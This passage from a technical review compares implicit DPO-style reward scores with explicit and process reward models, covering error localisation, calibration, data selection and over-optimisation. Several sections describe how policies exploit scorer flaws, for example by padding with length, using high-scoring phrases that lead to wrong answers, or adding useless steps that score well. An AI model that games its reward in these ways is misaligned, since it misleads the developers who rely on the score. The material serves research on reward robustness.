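| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, retrained | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
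| Llama 8B log-probability, no training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow models are PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. AutoPSV trains a model on outcomes, then uses it to label steps. The fairest comparison is with the two retrained methods, because they used the same problems and solutions as the implicit scorers.

The DPO version has the best average, but it leads the RLHFlow models by only 1.3 points, and one point on a single test is five problems. Only DPO and NCA beat every baseline. KTO did no better than AutoPSV and slightly worse than the last row, which is the reference model's log-probability before any training. That untrained score gains 6.7 points over a single attempt, compared with 11.3 for the DPO version.

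Removing the reference model from the trained DPO scorer did not reduce its accuracy either. This fits the RewardBench results, where DPO policies scored much lower on safety but slightly higher on reasoning without their reference models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a strong reference model already gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by that probability discards useful information. They also say that the derivation still holds, because omitting the reference model is equivalent to using one that treats all tokens as equally likely, and its constant contribution cancels. However, this contribution cancels only between texts of equal length, because each extra token adds the same constant.

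Collecting data and training took 38.8 times as much computation for a Math-Shepherd model as for the cross-entropy version of the implicit scorer. However, the implicit scorer is slower in use because it has to run a second model. Generating and scoring solutions took about 50% longer than with an ordinary PRM when Mistral 7B generated them, and 10% longer when Llama 70B did.

Adding more solutions per problem improved the scorers more than adding more problems did, and adding chat or programming data did not help. When the DPO scorer had to write the answers itself, it solved 25.8% of the problems, down from 45.2% before training. Razin and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them evidently holds for real maths problems too.

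In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO scorer further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Its average over the nine tests fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. The published loss also uses the absolute value of each step's score. If the code did the same, training would have pushed the scores of wrong steps towards zero but not below it. More importantly, the tests only measured how well the scorer chose solutions, which is not the main purpose of step labels.

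### Locating the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests how well a model locates errors. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sources, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on correct solutions, so it differs from the F1 score for safety filters. A model that never reports an error therefore scores zero.

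EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2 are released models that use the implicit method. The table compares the F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues report for them with those of other approaches. All the models in the table have 7 billion parameters except uPRM, which has 14 billion, and o1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published.

| Model | Source of training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
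|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Outcomes | 44.3 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Outcomes | 47.3 | 35.7 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| uPRM | None | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| FreePRM | Outcomes | 74.2 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human experts | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
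| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, checked by a larger model | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | No step-scoring training | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The implicit models do slightly better than the model trained on Math-Shepherd's compute-intensive labels, but far worse than the one trained on human labels. EurusPRM-Stage2 often reports errors that don't exist, accepting only 44.0% of the correct GSM8K solutions and 19.1% of the correct Omni-MATH ones. The Math-Shepherd model instead misses most errors. It accepts 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but finds only 4.0% of the errors.

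The threshold may be part of the reason. *ProcessBench* picks the threshold that gives each PRM its best F1 on GSM8K and uses it for everything else. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, which leave more chances for a good step to be wrongly flagged. If a scorer wrongly flags 10% of good steps, a correct solution passes 59% of the time with five steps but only 21% with 15. The slightly negative scores of ordinary good steps would make this worse, especially where the steps are longer.

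### Is the log-ratio to blame?

A lack of step labels cannot be the whole explanation, because *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lacked them and did much better. It assigns labels from the final answer, treating every step of a solution as right if the answer is right and as wrong otherwise. Many of these labels are false, so its classifier has a third option, a "buffer" for uncertain steps, and training gives extra weight to the last step. With a fifth of the data, the average F1 was 28.5 without these two features and 49.1 with them. A better training recipe might also improve the implicit models.

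Sun and colleagues list the EurusPRM models as trained on step labels, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as trained on labels for whole responses. If Sun and colleagues are right, the result looks worse for the implicit method, because training on step labels would have failed to improve it.

uPRM, described in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026), does without outcome labels as well. It inserts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. It scores about 13 solutions at a time, so that the model can use earlier ones as examples, and then trains a PRM to report the error positions that make the signs most probable. Asking the same language model about each solution separately gives an average F1 of only 37.

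FreePRM, uPRM and the PRMs trained on step labels all produce their judgments as a separate output, while the EurusPRM models compute a score from the probabilities of the solution's own words. Razin and colleagues traced the implicit reward's weakness on reworded answers to this difference, and it may explain the EurusPRM models' weakness here too. But the models also differ in training data, and uPRM differs in size. A fair test would be to train a log-ratio scorer and a separate classifier from the same model on the same outcomes, then run both on ProcessBench.

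### Why a poor error finder can still choose well

The gap between the methods nearly disappears when the task is to choose a solution. Ding and colleagues had several PRMs pick the best of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The EurusPRM models reached 68.3% and 69.2%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on human labels and 68.7% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. In a similar test by Gadetsky and colleagues, implicit scorers trained with cross-entropy and DPO reached 60.1% and 60.0%, while PRMs with step supervision reached 60.0% to 60.8%.

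Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they multiplied the step scores together. On a different mix of benchmarks, the EurusPRM models solved 61.6% and 62.0% of the problems, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but these scores are log-ratios, which are more naturally added. An operator should therefore test the rule for combining scores along with the scorer.

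A model may choose well among solutions without being good at judging their steps. Both EurusPRM models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In those cases they were mostly judging the answer. That approach fails when a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. Based on the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report, EurusPRM-Stage2 located the first error in about 112 of them, the model trained on human labels in about 174, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in about 290.

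A PRM can even be better than another at finding errors but worse at choosing among solutions. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at choosing, while the model trained on their own Monte Carlo labels was the best at choosing and much weaker at finding errors. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark with 83,456 labelled steps, tests judgments of every step and not just the first error. The best model scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people and 50 for random guessing. Across seven PRMs, benchmark scores had almost no correlation (−0.05) with success at choosing among eight solutions.

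Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, since its main uses are choosing solutions and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. That is reasonable for those purposes, but a teacher or programmer may need to know which line to correct.

### Where things stand

Most of these figures describe small models from 2024 and early 2025. Even then, the best error finder in the comparison was o1-mini, a general reasoning model that read the solution and identified the first wrong step. General models have since become much better at mathematics, so anyone who can afford to run one has little reason to locate errors with a log-ratio. The implicit method is still attractive for ranking many solutions cheaply when only the final answers have labels.

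*GPRM* (November 2026) evaluates a new PRM on both benchmarks and adds a test in which the scorer must find the first critical error in an AI agent's actions, for example while the agent shops on a simulated website. The equation for q_t also applies to a record of these actions, provided the scorer counts only the tokens the agent wrote, not the website's replies.

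## Score gaps as a measure of confidence

Choosing the best of several answers uses only the order of their scores. The gap between two scores could also be useful if it shows how far to trust their ranking. An operator could then accept rankings with large gaps automatically and send those with small gaps to a person.

If a margin is read as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response, the logistic function converts it into a probability. A margin of 1.39 means odds of four to one (80%), and a margin of 4.60 means 99 to one (99%). These probabilities would be calibrated if the policy were optimal, preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the training labels reflected how opinion divides. Real training rarely meets these conditions, so an analyst has to measure the calibration.

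### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts pairs into bins by the implied probability of the favoured response, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of pairs ranked correctly:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) · |share correct − average implied probability|, summed over all bins

The numbers in this example are invented.

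| Implied probability | Pairs | Average implied probability | Share correct | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 80 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 65–80% | 60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| 80–100% | 60 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.051 |

The ECE is 0.084, and the scorer is overconfident in every bin. It ranks 64% of the pairs correctly. If all the pairs in a bin have the same margin, halving every margin changes the average probabilities to 0.54, 0.62 and 0.77 and lowers the ECE to about 0.02, while the ranking accuracy stays at 64%. An operator can use temperature scaling, which fits the factor that multiplies the margins on labelled pairs from outside the training data.

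A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for predicting errors. A scorer that gave every favoured response a probability of 64% would have an ECE of zero here, but its scores couldn't be used to pick out the doubtful rankings. The analyst should therefore also check whether wrong rankings tend to have smaller margins than correct ones.

### Why good rankings can have bad probabilities

Because training normally ends before reaching DPO's optimum, the scale of the margins depends partly on β. A log-ratio gap of 10 implies a probability of 52% with β = 0.01, 73% with β = 0.1 and 99% with β = 0.5. An explicit reward model has no β, but its linear layer's weights also set a scale, which can be wrong.

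The size of the score gap is also unreliable because having only one label per pair makes the optimal margin infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens however large β is, and that it can easily happen with a few votes per pair too. If 80% of people prefer a response, three random voters will all choose it about half the time, making the preference look unanimous.

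Explicit reward models have the same problem, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that they are less affected in practice because developers regularise them, which keeps their rewards finite and too small to fit the labels fully. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise in this way. Explicit models would therefore be better calibrated, but the argument does not show by how much.

Length adds another distortion because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose that one response's log-ratio exceeds the other's by 0.05 per token, and β is 0.1. If both responses have 40 tokens, the margin is 0.2 and the implied probability is 55%. At 800 tokens, the margin is 4 and the probability is 98%. Both probabilities can be right only if people agree far more about long responses, and they may not, since the extra tokens may just repeat the same difference in tone. Temperature scaling cannot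 correct this because it multiplies every margin by the same factor, regardless of length.

### Attempts to fix the scale

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target. It penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and 1/(2β), so the optimal value of β times the gap is 0.5 for a pair with one label. When labels conflict, the optimal value is the difference between the two responses' average win rates. With two equally common responses and an 80:20 split of opinion, it is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.

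The logistic function would convert the gap of 0.3 to 57%, but the true probability is 80%, so it is the wrong conversion for an IPO policy. Adding 0.5 to the gap gives the right probability in this two-response case. The experiments used only toy problems with three or four possible responses. In one, each pair among three responses received a single label, and one response won both its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to the winner at every value of β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. The researchers measured the policy's probabilities but not its ECE.

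*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds two squared penalties to a DPO-style loss, which pull the implicit reward of the chosen response towards +0.5 and that of the rejected one towards −0.5. At those targets, the margin is 1 and the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is 73% for every pair, whether people are nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. The method therefore limits the scale of the rewards without teaching the policy how strong each preference is.

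In Cal-DPO, "calibrated" means that the implicit reward is on the same scale as the true reward. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish this from the usual sense, in which confidence matches the chance of being correct. They tested the quality of the trained policy. After training on UltraFeedback, Cal-DPO scored 34.87 on the school maths benchmark GSM8K, compared with 21.76 for DPO and 28.13 for the starting model. The rewards of chosen responses also stayed positive during Cal-DPO training but fell below zero under DPO. This could help someone who uses a fixed threshold, but it isn't evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

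Ordinary DPO uses only the direction of a preference, so *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* adds a margin for its strength, with a coefficient separate from β. This requires some information about strength, which a single vote does not provide.

### Choosing training pairs by their gap

Gaps can also help developers decide which preference pairs to train on. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) proposes keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps. The method uses an existing DPO policy and its reference model to score both responses in every pair. It then subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and keeps the pairs with the lowest 10% of results.

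A Llama 3 policy scored the pairs, and the selected pairs were then used to train other models. The baselines included all the data, a random 10%, and SDPO, a method that keeps pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty. Two other baselines were ZIP, which selects pairs by how poorly the text compresses, and DiverseEvol, which selects them by how much examples differ from one another. The table shows the overall RewardBench scores of explicit reward models trained from Gemma 2 2B.

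| Dataset | Pairs available | Lowest gaps, 10% | SDPO, 10% | Random, 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.56 | 69.23 | 68.82 | 70.08 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.88 | 73.06 | 71.89 | 78.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.27 | 71.93 | 70.18 | 73.91 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.24 | 75.15 | 73.92 | 75.62 |

The lowest-gap pairs scored higher than a random sample on all four datasets, though ZIP did slightly better than they did on RLHFlow, with 76.14. Using all the data gave a higher score than the lowest-gap pairs on three of the four. Qi and colleagues state that their subset beats the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their RewardBench results it does so in only 11 of 20 comparisons, counting the overall score and four category scores for each dataset. On reasoning, the subset scored lower than the full data on every dataset, including by 22 points on Skywork.

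The method worked better for training policies with DPO. For three datasets, policies trained on the small subset had higher length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on all the data. For UltraFeedback, the subset gave almost the same win rate as the full data (18.41% against 18.44%). On Skywork, scoring the data, selecting the subset and training on it took 83 minutes in total, while training on all the data took 126 minutes.

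Length doesn't explain the whole benefit. The selected Skywork pairs were longer than average, but choosing the longest 10% gave a RewardBench score of 73.02, below the 75.88 from choosing the pairs with the lowest gaps. Dividing each reward by the response's length before computing the gap lowered the score to 74.16. Two other pairs of scoring models worked nearly as well as the Llama 3 pair.

### Difficulty, noise or ignorance

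Qi and colleagues describe small gaps as a sign of difficulty, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, so a gap of −2 comes before a gap of zero. If the scorer matches fewer than 90% of the labels, as is common for implicit rewards, the lowest 10% consists entirely of pairs where it scores the rejected response higher.

Their theoretical argument doesn't fully support this choice. They show that the implied probability is most uncertain when the gap is zero, which would favour pairs with gaps near zero over pairs with strongly negative ones. They also point out that DPO updates the model more strongly on pairs with low gaps, but this depends on the gap under the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever gap another model gives it.

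A different approach is to treat a strongly negative gap as a sign of a labelling error and either remove the pair or reverse its label. The table compares the three policies using invented gaps.

| Gap | Implied probability that people agree with the label | Lowest-gap selection | Large-margin selection | Label-error filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 88% | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| +0.1 | 52% | Keep if room remains | Drop | Keep |
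| −2.0 | 12% | Keep first | Drop | Drop or reverse |

All three policies could be reasonable, because a low gap has several possible causes. The responses may be about equally good, so people disagree about which is better. The annotator may have clicked the wrong answer. Or the label may be right and the scorer wrong, perhaps because its training didn't cover the subject. In the last case, the pair is especially valuable for training.

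Even a calibrated gap of −2 doesn't prove that a label is wrong. About 12% of people would honestly give that label, and removing all their labels would make opinion look more unanimous than it is. That would encourage the very large margins that cause overconfidence.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that most of the lowest-gap labels were informative, since training on mostly false labels should have done worse than training on a random sample. But keeping only the lowest 5% of SHP reduced the RewardBench score from 70.56 to 62.83. That subset still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that scored 73.27, so its size is probably not the only reason for the drop. The pairs with the most negative gaps may be mislabeled more often. Asking several new annotators to label a sample of these pairs would test this. A split vote would suggest that the pair is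 difficult, a vote against the original label would suggest that the label is wrong, and a vote for it would suggest that the scorer made a mistake.

The scorer should be a model that was not trained on the pairs it checks. Xiao and colleagues' survey describes DPO as highly sensitive to noisy labels because the policy overfits its preference pairs. A policy that has memorised a wrong label will give it a positive gap, so the gap will not reveal the error.

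An ensemble, which combines several versions of a scorer, can help distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in people's choices. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, makes this distinction. Suppose the versions' average implied probability that people prefer one response to another is 50%. If every version gives 50%, they all predict divided opinion. If half give 90% and half give 10%, their predictions conflict, and more data might resolve the conflict. A single margin of zero cannot distinguish these cases. Even when the versions agree, their ranking may be wrong because they may share a bias.

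*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests estimating uncertainty either for each implicit reward or for the margin between them. The choice can matter when the two rewards vary together. Suppose three versions of a model give the first response rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the second −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The margin is always 0.4, but *RewardUQ* would count the ranking as uncertain because it compares the two rewards' ranges, which overlap at 0.3. The spread of the margin is the better measure of uncertainty when ranking two answers.

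In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO policies, each on a separate part of the preference data. For each response, they correct each policy's implicit reward for that policy's average on the prompt, then use the lowest corrected reward. Training on separate data should make the policies' mistakes less alike. They report that the method generates better text than DPO with four base models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, but this does not show that disagreement between the policies predicts ranking errors.

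### Measurements on the same data

*RewardUQ* comes closest to directly comparing the calibration of implicit and explicit scorers. Its implicit scorer is a DPO policy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network just before the final layer. The score for each response is the average of 20 implicit rewards, each computed with a different random dropout pattern. The explicit scorers are an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight fine-tuned adapters, and a linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty.

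The researchers trained models with all four methods on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then had them rank pairs from RewardBench. Calibration was similar across the methods with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and every ECE was below 0.1. But the researchers had first excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. Careful tuning can therefore make both kinds of score reasonably calibrated, and much of that calibration carries over to new data. The experiment does not show how an ordinary DPO policy, tuned for chat, would compare with an ordinary reward model.

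The settings selected for the DPO version were a β of 0.01, the smallest of the three values tried, and the highest learning rate. A downloaded policy trained with β = 0.1 may therefore need rescaling before its probabilities are usable.

*RewardUQ* also checks whether confident rankings are more often correct. No method was always best. When training started from ordinary Qwen 3 models, the DPO version and the adapter ensemble did better than methods that kept the language model frozen. The frozen methods improved greatly when they started from models already trained to score answers, so the starting model may matter more than whether the reward is implicit or explicit.

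Other studies leave the comparison between implicit and explicit scorers incomplete. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* trained both kinds on the same summaries, but it plotted calibration for the explicit model and compared the DPO policy only on accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured explicit scorers on RewardBench, where its best model had an ECE of 5.18% and the baseline had 26.72%. These figures are for ratings of bad, normal or good, so they aren't comparable with an ECE for pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each must pick the best of four answers, and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate.

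A matched test of a plain DPO policy and a plain explicit model, with ECE reported before and after rescaling, appears to be missing.

### Confidence in a preference and in a fact

Even a perfectly calibrated margin measures confidence about what people prefer, not about what is true. Two correct answers of equal quality should have a margin of zero, however certain the facts are. If 90% of annotators choose a fluent but false answer over a clumsy true one, the calibrated probability that the false answer is preferred is 90%.

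DPO can also change how confident a model is in its own answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with several methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For the maths and trivia questions, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string. A model can learn to prefer any answer to an empty one without learning which answers are right, so this setup may have been particularly unfavourable to DPO.

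*TUR-DPO* (2026) found a small change in the other direction, with average ECE falling from 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.101 after DPO. It calculated these figures from a separate verifier's probabilities and a judge's confidence, not from the log-ratio. Anyone using the log-ratio to detect factual errors would need to calibrate it against verified answers, since preference votes cannot show whether the favoured answer is true.

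## What happens when a system is optimised against the score

Most of the tests so far used fixed sets of texts. Developers also use scores to select a model's outputs, or to train the model to score higher. A scorer that is accurate on fixed texts can then fail, because selection and training favour outputs that it mistakenly scores too high.

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the scorer to wrongly rank it above all unflawed responses. The flaw appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so it hardly affects ranking accuracy. But choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses will select a flawed one about 63% of the time. Training can magnify the same error. Under the formula for the optimal policy, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A response with a probability of one in a million would then appear about 2% of the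 time.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect in explicit reward models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for other reward models. They then optimised against those models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score. It followed a different curve for each method, and the curves changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model.

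Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a policy's text becomes less and less like the reward model's training data as the policy trains. An implicit reward that misjudges paraphrases may be especially vulnerable to this drift.

### Labelling new answers with the score

Iterative DPO is a mild form of optimisation against a score. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a scorer labels a better and a worse one, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The cycle can repeat.

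Lin and colleagues ran this procedure on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B with each kind of scorer. Both scorers were trained on UltraFeedback, but the prompts for the new answers came from another dataset. The table shows length-corrected percentage win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Stage | Explicit labels | Implicit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| After ordinary DPO | 10.09 | 10.09 |
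| After one round of new labels | 13.56 | 11.02 |
| After two rounds | 13.86 | 11.13 |

The explicit model's labels added 3.77 points to the DPO policy's win rate, compared with 1.04 for the implicit reward's labels. Almost all of each gain came in the first round. The result fits the explicit model's higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, though it comes from a single small model.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gains from implicit labels. Its method, DICE, starts with a policy already trained with DPO. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and DICE selects the best and worst by the policy's own implicit reward. DICE also penalises long answers and mixes in some of the original preference pairs. For comparison, the researchers prompted the same policy to grade its answers from 0 to 5. These are length-corrected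 win rates on AlpacaEval 2, against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Round | Zephyr 7B: DICE | Zephyr 7B: prompted grades | Llama 3 8B: DICE | Llama 3 8B: prompted grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.69 | 12.69 | 18.20 | 18.20 |
| 1 | 19.03 | 15.36 | 25.08 | 20.30 |
| 2 | 20.71 | 14.14 | 27.55 | 21.80 |
| 3 | 14.02 | 13.95 | 20.61 | 16.86 |

DICE produced real gains for two rounds and also did best on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. The gains don't depend on new information about people's preferences, because the labels come from a model already trained on the original pairs. Chen and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from training on the policy's own recent answers. Two further rounds of DPO on the original pairs alone reduced Zephyr's win rate to 4.96%.

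The third round lost most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts was partly to blame, but the mathematics suggests another reason. Let π₀ be the original reference model and π₁ the DPO policy. If π₁ becomes the new reference model and training maximises the old implicit reward with the same β, the optimal policy is

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · [π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] / Z(x)

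Apart from a constant for each prompt, this doubles every log-ratio to the original model, and another round would bring it to three times its original value. If the first DPO training made a stock phrase ten times as probable relative to its alternatives, the next two rounds would raise that factor to 100 and then 1,000. Each round repeats the original change and any mistakes in it. DICE departs from this ideal case by training only on the best and worst answers and mixing in old data, which should slow the process.

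Reinforcement learning directly against the implicit reward achieved little. Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose from 12.69 to 13.32, but its raw win rate fell from 10.71 to 8.55. Chen and colleagues say that better settings might help, but a policy is already optimal for its own log-ratio, so it can gain nothing from this training unless the penalty or the reference model changes.

They also compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model on the same UltraFeedback pairs. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. This appears to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the pairs came from the dataset DICE built from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so the implicit reward's margins were unusually large on them. A random sample of answer pairs would be a fairer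 test.

### How much of the gain depends on length

Before any correction, the answers that Zephyr's implicit reward chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for every character:

corrected score = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − α · length

It sets α so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. For Zephyr, α = 0.023 changed the average difference in length from 1,031 characters to −21. The next table shows the effect after one round of training on self-labelled answers only.

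| Penalty per character | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |

Without the length penalty, the first round raises the length-corrected win rate only 0.6 points above the starting model's 12.69, so most of that round's gain depends on the penalty. Doubling the penalty makes the answers too short and removes most of the benefit. If length also biased the implicit labels in Lin and colleagues' experiment, that would explain part of their small gain.

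Matching the average lengths doesn't remove length bias from individual pairs. The scorer could still favour a padded answer to one prompt and an overly brief answer to another, and the two errors would cancel in the average.

### Over-optimisation in direct preference training

Ordinary DPO can over-optimise even though it uses a fixed dataset and no separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss stops falling once the margin reaches a set size. They tried seven values of β for each method. A smaller β gives the policy a larger KL budget, so it can move further from the reference model.

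GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones for 256 new posts. With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with large KL budgets usually did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse while moving further from the reference model. The smallest model declined soonest. IPO was the most resistant to this decline, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all.

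A formula from the earlier work on explicit reward models fits these curves well:

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the true quality, and a and b are fitted constants. Rafailov and colleagues use the win rate in place of R. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its slope is zero. With a = 2 and b = 1, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and the formula returns to zero at about 55. A quadratic curve in d fits almost as well, so the data support the hump shape more strongly than this formula.

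Over-optimisation is partly a matter of length. On the policies' own summaries, length explained more of the implicit reward for smaller models and smaller KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features. But adding a length penalty to the training loss did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies were evidently exploiting other features too.

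The researchers also compared each policy's win rate with its implicit reward's ranking accuracy. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Developers therefore can't rely on ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training. It can still be useful for judging a scorer, since a model can rank responses well even if it writes poor ones.

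### Updating the scorer during training

One response to exploitation is to keep training the scorer on the outputs it has to judge. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PRIME. It starts with three copies of a fine-tuned model: a solver, which writes solutions to maths and programming problems; a scorer, whose probabilities form the top of the log-ratio; and a frozen reference model.

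Each training step has five parts:

1. The solver writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests on the code. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the solver.
3. The scorer and reference model give every token an implicit reward, with β = 0.05.
4. The scorer trains on the new solutions, learning to give correct ones a high total reward and incorrect ones a low total.
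5. The solver trains on the token rewards and the checked outcomes together.

In the last part, PRIME takes each solution's outcome and subtracts the average outcome of the other three solutions to the same problem. If only one of the four is correct, it gets 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. PRIME similarly subtracts a baseline from the token rewards.

Suppose the solver finds a phrase that gets high token rewards but leads to wrong answers. The program marks these solutions wrong, and the next update lowers their total reward, so the solver gains less by using the phrase. A frozen scorer would keep rewarding it. The log-ratio makes this correction easier because, as Yuan and colleagues showed, it needs no step labels.

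The update cannot catch every exploit. If a solver pads correct solutions with useless steps that score highly, the program still marks the solutions correct. PRIME also needs an answer that a program can check, and essays and advice rarely have one.

In the main experiment, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an average score of 28.8 on seven maths and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, it reached 41.0 with PRIME and 36.9 with outcome rewards alone. With PRIME, it reached 43.9 after 592 steps. The outcome-only method needed 2.5 times as many steps as PRIME to reach the same training reward.

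Cui and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer was essential. The best scorer started as a plain copy of the fine-tuned model and was updated during training. It did better than EurusPRM, which had already been trained on additional solutions, whether EurusPRM was frozen or also updated. Training the scorer on the solver's current output seems to matter more than training it beforehand. The evidence that updating reduces exploitation is indirect, because it consists of better benchmark results and not a count of exploited rewards.

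A model may also be able to exploit how a method combines token or step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that adding up future rewards also adds up their errors, so a model can gain from steps that score higher than they should. For example, five useless steps scored +0.1 each would outweigh a mistake scored −0.3. A method called PURE counters this by giving most of the weight to the lowest-scoring step.

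*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the approach to AI agents. It trains the scorer on pairs of complete attempts at a task, using a DPO-style loss, and replaces the fixed reference model with a recent version of the agent. The score then measures change from the agent's recent behaviour, so its meaning shifts during training.

### Rewards from one model's own probabilities

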